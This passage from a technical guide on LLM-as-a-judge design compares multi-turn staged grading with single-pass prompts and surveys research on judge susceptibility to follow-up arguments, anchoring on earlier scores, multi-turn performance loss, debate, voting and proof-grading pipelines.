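In a conversation, a program can wait to request scores until the judge has finished its findings, as the locked-evidence method does. To see what else changes, suppose the program sends the five stages of the ice prompt as five messages instead of one.

### The ice task as a conversation

| Message | What the program sends | What it can check before the next message |
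|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the criteria, with a request to restate the task | Whether the reply mentions all three criteria |
| 2 | The pupil's answer, with a request to copy the relevant passages | Whether each quotation appears word for word in the answer |
| 3 | A request to rule on each criterion | Whether there are three rulings, each with a passage |
| 4 | A request to look for conflicts and double penalties | Whether any ruling has changed |
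| 5 | A request for the total | Whether the total equals the number of criteria met |

Software joins the messages and replies into one long text, with markers that show which parts came from the user and which from the model. If x₁ to x₅ are the program's messages and r₁ to r₄ are the judge's first four replies, the judge draws its score from

P(s | x₁, r₁, x₂, r₂, x₃, r₃, x₄, r₄, x₅)

In a single pass, the judge draws the score from P(s | x, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄), where x contains everything in the five messages. By the last stage of the multi-turn version, the judge has nearly the same words in its context, but in a different order and with extra markers. If the first message contained the whole prompt and the other four contained only "continue", even the order would be almost the same, and there would be little reason to expect a different score.

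In the version in the table, the judge restates the task before it receives the pupil's answer. It draws r₁ from P(r₁ | x₁) instead of P(r₁ | x), so a persuasive answer can't influence the restatement.

The program, or a person, can also correct a stage before the judge builds on it. If the judge misquotes the pupil, the program can replace the faulty reply with a corrected one, and the judge continues from the corrected text. The program can instead object in the next message, but this leaves the error in the judge's context and adds an argument from the user, which can itself affect the judgment.

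The markers may matter because a model can treat text marked as its own differently from other text. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced GPT-5.2's side of some conversations with unrelated text of the same length. In one case, the model apologized, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a judge could treat findings as its own when a program had written them into its side of the conversation.

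Finally, a conversation can lose reasoning that a single pass keeps. Many recent models write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before each visible reply. In a single pass, that reasoning stays in the model's context until it has written the score, but in a conversation the software may drop it between messages. Huang and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex clear or compress earlier reasoning to save space. Services differ, so developers need to check the current documentation for theirs. If the judge worked out in its chain of thought that shrinking would make ice denser but wrote only "(b) not met" in its reply, it may start the weighing stage without that step. Requiring a visible reason for every ruling avoids this problem.

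### Arguments that arrive as a follow-up

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models accept an opposing argument more readily when it comes as the user's next message. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and general knowledge, and wrote out their reasoning. For each model, the researchers collected questions on which another model gave a different answer. They aimed for the first model to be right on half of these questions and the other model to be right on the rest.

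In the follow-up condition, the program sent the other model's full reasoning as the user's next message and asked for a final choice that took both analyses into account. In the side-by-side condition, the same model received the question and both answers in one message and picked the one it judged more accurate. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the opposing answer.

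| Model | Wrong argument, follow-up | Wrong argument, side by side | Right argument, follow-up | Right argument, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
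| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 55.7 |

Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when it came as a follow-up than when it was presented side by side, though the difference was not significant for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Across all cases, the models accepted 56.1% of the arguments as follow-ups and 43.6% side by side.

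The follow-ups made the models accept more right arguments as well as more wrong ones, so these figures overstate the change in accuracy. If half the challenges are right and models keep their first answer when they reject one, average accuracy would be about 62% when the answers are presented side by side and 61% when the challenge comes as a follow-up. The drop would be much larger for some models. Llama-3.3-70B would fall from about 63% to 56%, while GPT-4.1 would stay at about 63%.

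Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the willingness to accept. If H is the share of right arguments a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the judge is more willing to accept. With the average rates in the table, d′ is 0.64 side by side and 0.54 with a follow-up, while c falls from 0.18 to −0.15. These figures are rough because they combine very different models, but they suggest that the follow-up mainly made judges more willing to agree.

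The wording of the follow-up had a larger effect than its place in the conversation. When the user's message gave only the other answer's letter and formally asked the model to assess it, the models switched answers 24.1% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they switched 84.5% of the time, and 75.7% of the time when their first answer had been right. Neither message gave a reason. The models may have treated the statement as a correction from someone who knew the answer. A reviewer who wants a judge to recheck a stage should therefore ask it to reconsider the evidence without stating a verdict.

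A judge can also be too easily persuaded when there are no earlier turns. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models that read both images and text whether an answer to a question about an image was correct. Some prompts gave only the answer, and others added an explanation supporting it. A plain explanation reduced the average rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right ones. As with the follow-ups, the models became more willing to accept answers (c fell by 0.39), but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

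The effect varied across judges and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, though Luna was misled on a second set of images. Asking the judges to reason before their verdict did not remove the effect. Cai and colleagues also told ten judges to decide conservatively, which helped only some of them. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

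A staged conversation like the one about ice contains an opposing argument only if a program or a person disputes a finding, or if the design has judges debate one another. When a finding is disputed, the results support presenting both readings side by side in a new request. Kim and Khashabi recommend the same to users who want to correct a model.

### Earlier scores in the judge's context

A judge's score can affect its later scores for the same piece of work, as well as its scores for other criteria. This matters when a writer, human or machine, revises a text until a judge accepts it. If the judge grades every draft in the same conversation, its score for the first draft is in its context when it grades the second.

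Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of earlier scores on eight judges. They used 20 texts of fair to good quality: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance, under three conditions:

- The prompt gave no history.
- The prompt described the text as a revision.
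- The prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the judges did not know it was random. The text never changed. The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's d is the change in average score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
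|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The change in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, but it was tiny for two of the others. The change was also much smaller on code reviews (−0.05 on average) than on the other kinds of text (−0.28 to −0.34).

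It's unclear how much of this is anchoring in the strict sense, in which a higher earlier score leads to a higher new one. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full record. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. But on one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The full record also added an attempt number, so Kapetanovic and colleagues can't attribute the whole effect to the earlier score. They never showed a judge an earlier score of 4 or more, which might have raised the new one.

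They tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on that summary. One prompt required the judge to analyze each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring, much as a single-pass staged prompt does. The other told it to disregard earlier scores and attempt numbers. Adding the full record lowered the score by 0.43 with the plain prompt, 0.63 with the analysis prompt and 0.46 with the warning. The analysis prompt looks harmful mainly because it raised the score given without the record, from 4.25 to 4.46. With the record, the plain and analysis prompts produced almost identical scores (3.82 and 3.83).

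The researchers then tested categories instead of scores. A messaging company had 441 items that people had placed in one of three classes, such as "compliant". An older classifier had labeled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 labeled all of them again, with and without a wrong earlier label in the prompt. Pooling the two groups gives these accuracies:

| Prompt | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label | Change (percentage points) |
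|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.8% | 39.7% | −9.1 |
| Analysis of each criterion | 52.4% | 42.4% | −10.0 |
| Warning to disregard the record | 51.9% | 48.3% | −3.6 |

The staged analysis improved accuracy slightly but did not protect against the earlier label. The warning removed more than half of the loss, although it had failed on the summary. Neither remedy is reliable enough to use without testing it on the specific judge and task. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler, and sending each draft in a new request does that automatically.

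These judges read the earlier score as a note inside a single prompt, so the study shows that an earlier verdict can influence a single-pass judge too. It doesn't show whether the influence is stronger when the score is in the judge's own earlier message. GPT-5.2's apology for text it had not written is a reason to suspect it could be, but testing this would require comparing the effect of the same score in both places.

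### When a task arrives in pieces

The largest reported drop in performance from multi-turn conversation is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025). They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. The user mentions only in the last piece that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before then will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight of the 20 snowballs melt each hour, leaving 12.

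The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model received the original instruction at once. Splitting the instructions across just two messages was enough to lower performance. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, performance stayed at 95.1% of the original level, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss.

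Conversations reduced consistency more than they reduced the best results. The researchers ran each instruction ten times, taking the 90th percentile score as the best result and the 10th as the worst. In conversations, the best results were 16% lower, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero helped much less than it did with one message. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, GPT-4o's gap was 29.7 points in conversations, compared with 2.8 when it received the full instruction at once.

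In two further tests, the user repeated the information, either by restating everything in a final message or by repeating all the pieces so far in every message. The table gives average performance on four of the tasks.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
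| One piece per message, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to judging. The final message gives the model all the information together, as in the second row, but GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. The main difference is the earlier conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to offer a full solution too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on that solution when more information arrives.

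A judge with staged instructions is in a better position because the program can give it the question, the answer and the whole rubric at the start, leaving only the next step to reveal later, and because much of its work divides into independent parts. The researchers tested translation with two new sentences per message and found no loss. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the full document at once and 40.9 over several messages. They expect the problem mostly when a model has to write something complex, where each new piece changes the whole solution, and less in classification. Deciding whether the pupil names density is a small classification, and later rulings don't need to change it. An overall grade is more vulnerable because every new finding can alter it.

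The findings therefore don't justify expecting a 39% loss, or any loss, in a well-designed judging conversation. They do show that withholding material involves a trade-off, because it keeps the material from influencing an early stage but leaves gaps that the model may fill with a guess. In the ice conversation, withholding the pupil's answer from the first stage is fairly safe, because the judge doesn't need it to restate the task. Asking for a provisional score before revealing the third criterion would be much riskier, because the judge would have to revise a total it had already given.

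All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models among them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Huang and colleagues reran 103 of the arithmetic problems on models released in 2025 and found accuracy similar to the earlier results when the full conversation stayed in context. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loss may now be smaller.

### Removing the model's own replies

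In that rerun, Huang and colleagues also replaced the model's earlier replies with a short placeholder, keeping only the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. In some cases, the model had invented a detail in an early reply and carried it through to the final answer. In another case, faulty early reasoning had led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

They then took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from public chat logs and had four models answer the later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 judged which answer was better, and one of the researchers agreed with its quality verdicts in 74 of 80 cases. For each alternative to the full history, the table counts the models that did at least as well as they did with the full history, ignoring small gaps.

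| What the model could see | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The replies in these logs mostly came from other, older models. The researchers compared giving each model its own earlier replies with leaving them out, and the models often did about as well either way. This is partly because people change the subject, and about 36% of the later messages made sense without any history.

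A judge in a staged conversation depends on its history much more than a chatbot does. The request for a total in message 5 makes no sense without the rulings from message 3, so deleting the judge's replies would force it to regrade the answer from scratch. Short summaries are more promising. A program could keep each ruling with its quotation and drop the rest of the discussion. Tapwal and colleagues did something similar when they had the judge score from locked notes. If one conversation covers a whole class, the program should also drop everything about the previous pupil, because the next pupil's answer does not depend on it.

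Claude Haiku 4.5 searched 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for errors or habits carried over from earlier in the conversation and flagged 14.3% of them. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. A judge might similarly defend its first ruling when asked to look for conflicts.

The researchers tested whether the length of the history alone caused the problems. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the new answers contained the flagged problem. Length alone is therefore an unlikely cause, but the result partly follows from the design, since a model can't repeat an error that is no longer in its context.

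A single staged response has the same weakness, but in a conversation a program can remove or shorten the earlier stages before sending the next instruction. If the developer doesn't have it do so, every earlier mistake carries forward.

### Splitting the material to be judged

Splitting the material across prompts, as distinct from splitting the judge's work, caused trouble in an early test. MT-Bench items have two turns, so a judge comparing two chatbots has to consider four responses. Zheng and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the two turns in separate prompts. GPT-4 had difficulty finding the chatbots' earlier responses, and in one published example it reached a wrong verdict after referring to the wrong text. Putting both full conversations into one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem.

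They gave no error rates for either design, and GPT-4 in 2023 was much weaker than current judges, so the size of the effect is unknown. The cause is easier to generalize. A judge can't grade the answer to a follow-up such as "Rewrite your previous response" without seeing the earlier response. Any design that splits a long item across calls has to give each call the parts it depends on.

Newer benchmarks directly test whether a judge can keep track of the turns in a conversation. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge two complete conversations, one of which has a single flaw in a single turn. The judge earns credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw. The 21 judges differed widely, and the weaker ones tended to name the same type of flaw repeatedly. Rewriting the prompt for one mid-ranked judge did not bring it up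 to the level of the best judges at its price, so when a judge loses track of the turns, switching to a stronger model may help more than rearranging them.

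## Direct comparisons of single-pass judges and pipelines

Several research groups have tested complete pipelines and single prompts on the same human-graded items. Some pipelines split the grading by criterion, but most rely on debate, verification or voting.

### How debate, verification and voting work

In a debate, several copies of a model argue about an item before one of them, or a separate judge, decides. For the pupil's answer about ice, one copy might argue for 3 points because the pupil names density, and another for 2 because water doesn't shrink when it freezes. Each copy reads what the others wrote, so both good objections and persuasive mistakes can spread.

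In Chain-of-Verification, the judge drafts a grade with reasons, writes questions that could expose errors in the draft, answers those questions, and revises the grade. If the draft gives the pupil 3 points, one question might be "Does water shrink when it freezes?" The program can ask this in a separate call that leaves out the draft, so the judge isn't biased toward defending it. The method can only catch errors that the judge's questions cover.

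In voting, the program runs the same prompt several times and takes the most common verdict, or the mean or median score. Voting over several chains of thought is also called self-consistency. Its effect on accuracy depends on how the errors are spread across items. If a judge is right about an item in 70% of its runs, the majority of nine independent runs will be right about 90% of the time. If it is right in only 30% of runs, that figure falls to about 10%. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds of item, voting makes the judge much more consistent but leaves its accuracy at 50%.

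### Fifteen procedures on 25 models

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 25 open models from 2023 and 2024 with each of 15 judging procedures, on picking the better response in 1,030 pairs. The pairs came from four human-labeled sets: the ordinary and the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a sample of MT-Bench, and InstruSum, which contains summaries written to specific instructions. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives the models' average accuracy with ten of the procedures.

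| Procedure | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze each response alone, then compare | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Write metrics and a reference answer, then judge | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 67.6 |
| Direct verdict | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Vote over nine chains of thought | 74.9 | 54.1 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 66.2 |
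| Free chain of thought | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Several aspects in separate passes | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| List the differences, then explain the choice | 71.2 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Debate, one round | 68.0 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.4 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Several aspects in one pass | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

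The closest comparison between single-pass staged judging and a pipeline is between the two procedures that examine several aspects. In both, the judge assesses qualities such as accuracy and fluency before it picks a winner. One does this in a single response, while the other assesses each aspect in its own call and gives the notes to a final call. Separate calls were 2.8 points more accurate on average, but the advantage ranged from 7.5 points on the ordinary LLMBar pairs to zero on InstruSum. Separate calls also allow more analysis in total, so some of the gain may come from the longer analysis.

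Both procedures still did worse than a direct verdict with no written analysis. For separate passes, the adversarial pairs account for the whole loss. On the other three sets, separate passes averaged 70.6%, compared with 70.5% for the direct verdict and 67.5% for one pass. The worse response in an adversarial pair often reads better, so a judge that has to assess fluency will find something to praise in it. The loss on these pairs is therefore probably due more to the choice of aspects than to whether the judge assesses them in one pass or separately.

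That explanation doesn't cover the procedure in which the judge lists the differences between the responses and then explains its choice. This procedure also uses ordered steps in a single response, but it has no fixed list of qualities to distract the judge. It still did worse than both the direct verdict and a free chain of thought on all four sets.

The most accurate procedure on average was a pipeline in which the judge analyzes each response without seeing the other and then compares them. Its lead comes from the adversarial pairs, where it beat the direct verdict by 8.3 points. On InstruSum, it scored 2.2 points below the direct verdict. A polished response may be less misleading when the judge can't yet compare it with a plainer one. Reordering the stages of a single prompt could not reproduce this separation, because the prompt contains both responses from the start.

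### Stronger models and different test sets

Many of the 25 models were poor judges. Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B, for instance, were right about half the time, so the averages say little about capable ones. Liu and colleagues also report the best accuracy that any model achieved with each procedure on each set. Averaged over the four sets, the results were:

| Procedure | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Write metrics and a reference answer, then judge | 86.9 |
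| Vote over nine chains of thought | 86.1 |
| Analyze each response alone, then compare | 85.8 |
| Free chain of thought | 85.2 |
| Direct verdict | 84.8 |
| Debate, two rounds | 84.1 |
| Several aspects in separate passes | 82.0 |
| Several aspects in one pass | 78.0 |

With the best models, a free chain of thought scored slightly above the direct verdict, and debate scored less than a point below the direct verdict. Examining several aspects in one pass scored 6.8 points below it. Choosing the best model after seeing the results inflates all of these figures, so differences of about a point mean little.

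Which prompt scores higher can also depend on the test set. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the judging prompts of three popular chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. These prompts often contain detailed instructions for carrying out the evaluation and formatting the output. On MT-Bench, they scored between 83.2% and 84.0%, compared with 79.8% for the direct verdict. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, they scored between 70.2% and 78.8%, compared with 84.5% for the direct verdict.

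The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of procedure. Model averages across the 15 procedures ranged from 50.3% to 84.2%, while procedure averages across the models ranged from 60.8% to 67.9%. Weaker models tended to gain more from their best procedure, with an average gain of 9.4 points for Mistral-7B and 2.9 for Llama-3.1-70B. These figures, too, depend on choosing the best procedure after seeing the results.

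### Structured reasoning and reference answers in mathematics

Evidence from mathematics is more favorable to ordered reasoning. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) compares grading strategies on two sets of human-graded solutions to competition problems, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Unconstrained chain of thought often made the judges less consistent and did not significantly change their performance. Structured chain of thought recovered that loss and often agreed better with human grades than scoring without written reasoning. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

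This is the most direct support so far for single-pass staged judging. It differs from the REIFE result, possibly because the tasks differ. A judge can check a proof's steps in order, and one false step can lower the grade. Choosing the better of two chatbot replies may depend on a single obvious difference, which the judge can overlook in a long analysis.

The pipelines G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification and debate consistently did worse than simpler strategies on the same mathematics problems. Comparative prompting, in which the judge explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single response, did best overall. Its correlation with human grades was among the top three of the strategies on all five models tested, and the highest on three of them.

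A comparative prompt for a proof could ask the judge to:

1. list the main claims that the reference solution proves;
2. find the corresponding claim in the student's solution, or note that it is missing;
3. decide whether each difference is a valid alternative or an error;
4. give a score based on what the student has proved.

The comparison gives the judge something definite to look for, which makes a missing step easier to notice. It could also make the judge mark down a correct proof that takes another route, so a step like the third is useful.

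Comparative prompting sets the order of the judge's steps and also uses a reference answer, so if it outperformed a strategy without a reference answer, that would not show that its stages are better.

*Mixture of Graders* (ICML 2026) extends the comparison to 13 strategies. Its main test set has 500 problems and 1,000 annotated solutions. Comparative prompting was again the strongest single strategy on average, but in 76% of cases a different strategy was best for the problem.

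That figure is weak evidence for varying the procedure, because chance alone could produce a higher one. If all 13 strategies were equally good and luck decided which came closest to the human grade, each would fail to come closest on about 12 problems in 13, or 92%. Better evidence comes from a small language model trained to choose a strategy for each problem, given only the problem and its reference. It beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge on Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and lowered the mean squared error by as much as 27.8%, which cuts the typical error in a grade by about 15%. Some problems therefore suit some strategies better, but the gain comes from choosing well among the strategies, not from adding calls to every problem.

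### Proof grading with the same materials

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) makes it easier to separate the effect of reference answers from the effect of stages. Experts scored 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers then varied the information given to the judge and the judging procedure. One pipeline first decided whether the proof was correct and identified its key errors, then scored it in a second call. The table shows the average difference in points between the judge's score and the experts' score, so lower is better.

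| Procedure | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One call, problem and solution only | 1.680 | 1.914 |
| One call with a reference solution | 1.330 | 1.504 |
| One call with a marking scheme | 1.069 | 1.234 |
| One call with both | 0.964 | 1.367 |
| Two calls with both: errors first, then the score | 1.065 | 1.245 |

The last two rows use the same materials, so their difference measures the effect of the two-call procedure. The pipeline increased o3's error by 0.10 points and reduced o4-mini's by 0.12. Both changes are within the margins of error of the single-call figures (0.12 and 0.19), although a paired test would be more sensitive. By comparison, giving o3 both documents cut its error by 0.72.

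Even the apparent gain for o4-mini did not require a second call. A single call did about as well as the pipeline when it included only the marking scheme, and also when it included both documents and a stricter instruction to follow the scheme (an error of 1.266). o4-mini seems to have graded too leniently when the prompt left room for interpretation. Looking for errors first may have corrected this, as did these simpler changes to the prompt.

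Ma and colleagues also tried a three-call pipeline in which the judge grades the proof, criticizes its own assessment and gives a final verdict. For o3, the average error fell from 1.107 after the first call to 1.055 after the second, then rose to 1.058 after the third. For o4-mini, it rose from 1.400 to 1.433, then fell to 1.424. The third call made no useful difference for either model. Taking the median of five independent o3 runs, however, lowered the error from an average of 0.981 to 0.926.

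The judge used the same marking schemes as the human graders, which limits all these results. Its accuracy fell when it received a newly generated scheme, so a judge with a less closely matched scheme would gain less from that scheme than the table suggests.

*RefGrader* (2025), by contrast, argues for multi-step workflows. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in a single step, could reliably flag incorrect solutions but struggled to award the right partial credit. Part of that weakness may come from missing information. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the same model, grading in a single call, scored proofs 1.50 points too high on average when it had only the problem and the solution, and 0.15 points too high when it also had a marking scheme.

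*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams, written by students more like the pupils in the ice example. Its standard prompt sets out three stages in a single pass. The judge analyzes the student's steps against the rubric, identifies which are correct, and then adds up the score. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 37.7% of the answers and was off by at least two points on 28.7%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points.

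None of the more elaborate procedures brought the model close to that level. Adding an explicit verification phase lowered exact agreement to 35.3% and raised the share of large errors to 34.8%, about 14 more answers. Voting among several agents raised exact agreement to 38.8% but also raised large errors, to 31.2%. With 224 answers, differences of this size could be due to chance. Mao and colleagues found that the judge often awarded partial credit where the experts gave none, and a second pass by a judge that applies the same standard for partial credit would not change that.

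### A pipeline that did better than voting

The best recent result for a pipeline comes from Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. Their method starts from every possible grade instead of asking the judge for one. It works in three steps:

1. The judge writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7.
2. In each of 16 rounds, the program picks one grade, and the same model rates from 1 to 5 how fair that grade and its justification are.
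3. The program settles on the grade that the ratings favor.

To choose which grade to rate next, the program uses a formula from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with how to divide a limited number of trials among uncertain options. It picks the grade g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c √(2 ln t / N_g)

Here t is the round number, N_g is the number of times g has already been rated, and ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first term favors grades with high ratings, and the second favors grades with few ratings. The program has each of the eight grades rated once, then spends most of the other eight rounds on the plausible ones. The constant c, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls how much the program explores.

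The test used 48 flawed solutions to six Olympiad problems, which human experts had graded from 0 to 7. All judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The first three columns of figures give quadratic weighted kappa, which was 0.76 between the human experts. The last two show how far the judges' scores were above or below the human scores on average.

| Judge | One answer | Majority of 16 | Search over grades | Average offset, majority | Average offset, search |
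|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The search helped the three judges that had scored too generously and made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had been slightly harsh. Voting can't remove a generous bias that every run shares, but making the judge argue for a 2 as well as a 6 may remove it, because the judge has to look for faults that would justify the lower grade. Testing a single-pass prompt that requires the same arguments before the score would show whether the separate ratings are necessary.

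The comparison with voting favors the search in two ways. The search uses 16 ratings in addition to the eight justifications, so it uses more computation than 16 votes. Ospanov and colleagues also ran their judges at a temperature of 0.1, which made repeated runs nearly identical and left voting little to correct. They acknowledge that this kept the gap between one sample and several small. The sizes of the gains are also uncertain because there were only 48 solutions.

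### Repeated samples as the rival to beat

A pipeline with eight calls needs to do better than eight runs of a simple prompt, since a developer could run those instead. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, measured how well such repeated runs can perform. Lail, who works at Composo AI, used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning mode turned off. The judge assessed each of four responses in a separate request, giving a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10. It succeeded only if the right response had the highest average score with no tie.

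| Samples per response | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| 8 | 81.5% | 79.2% | 71.4% |

Eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, while nine votes in REIFE gained only 0.6 points over a single chain of thought. Ties probably explain much of the difference. With one sample, GPT-5.4 produced 353 ties in 1,729 examples, all of which counted as errors. With eight, it produced only 77. If every tie had been between the right response and one other, and a coin flip had settled it, one sample would have scored about 81.9% and eight samples about 83.7%, a gain of less than two points. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the scoring rule could inflate the benefit. In REIFE, each judge named a winner, so averaging had no ties to break.

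A developer who ranks responses by score still benefits from breaking ties correctly, whatever the cause. Eight samples from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4 and were 7.5 points more accurate. To compete, a multi-stage pipeline built on the larger model would have to match that accuracy at a similar price.

Adding a more specific criterion reliably improved on repeated samples alone, but more complicated schemes did not:

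- A one-sentence criterion suited to the type of question, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, added 3.0 points with one sample and 2.1 with eight. It needs no extra calls.
- Adding an already scored example to the prompt gained one or two points with a single sample and almost nothing with eight. Combined with the criterion, it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6%.
- Blending scores from the large and mini models, with weights that depended on how much the mini model's scores varied, reached 80.2% on examples held back for testing. Eight samples from the large model alone scored 81.5% on the full set.

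Lail did not test debate or separate calls for each criterion, so these results don't rule out either method. But they do mean that a single run is too weak a baseline for such pipelines. REIFE compared debate with a fairer baseline, a vote over nine chains of thought. The vote averaged 66.2% and debate about 62%.

### The same budget for thinking

Another way to equalize the comparison is to limit the total amount of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* for questions that require several linked facts. A single call could use the whole reasoning budget, while a pipeline had to divide it among its calls. The models answered questions and did not grade text, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

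They begin with a mathematical argument for the single call. Let Y be the right answer, C everything available to the single call, and M the messages that a pipeline passes on. Because the pipeline produces M from C, the data processing inequality from information theory gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the right answer than the text it summarizes. If the first call in an ice-grading pipeline leaves the false sentence out of its notes, a final call that reads only the notes has no way to recover it.

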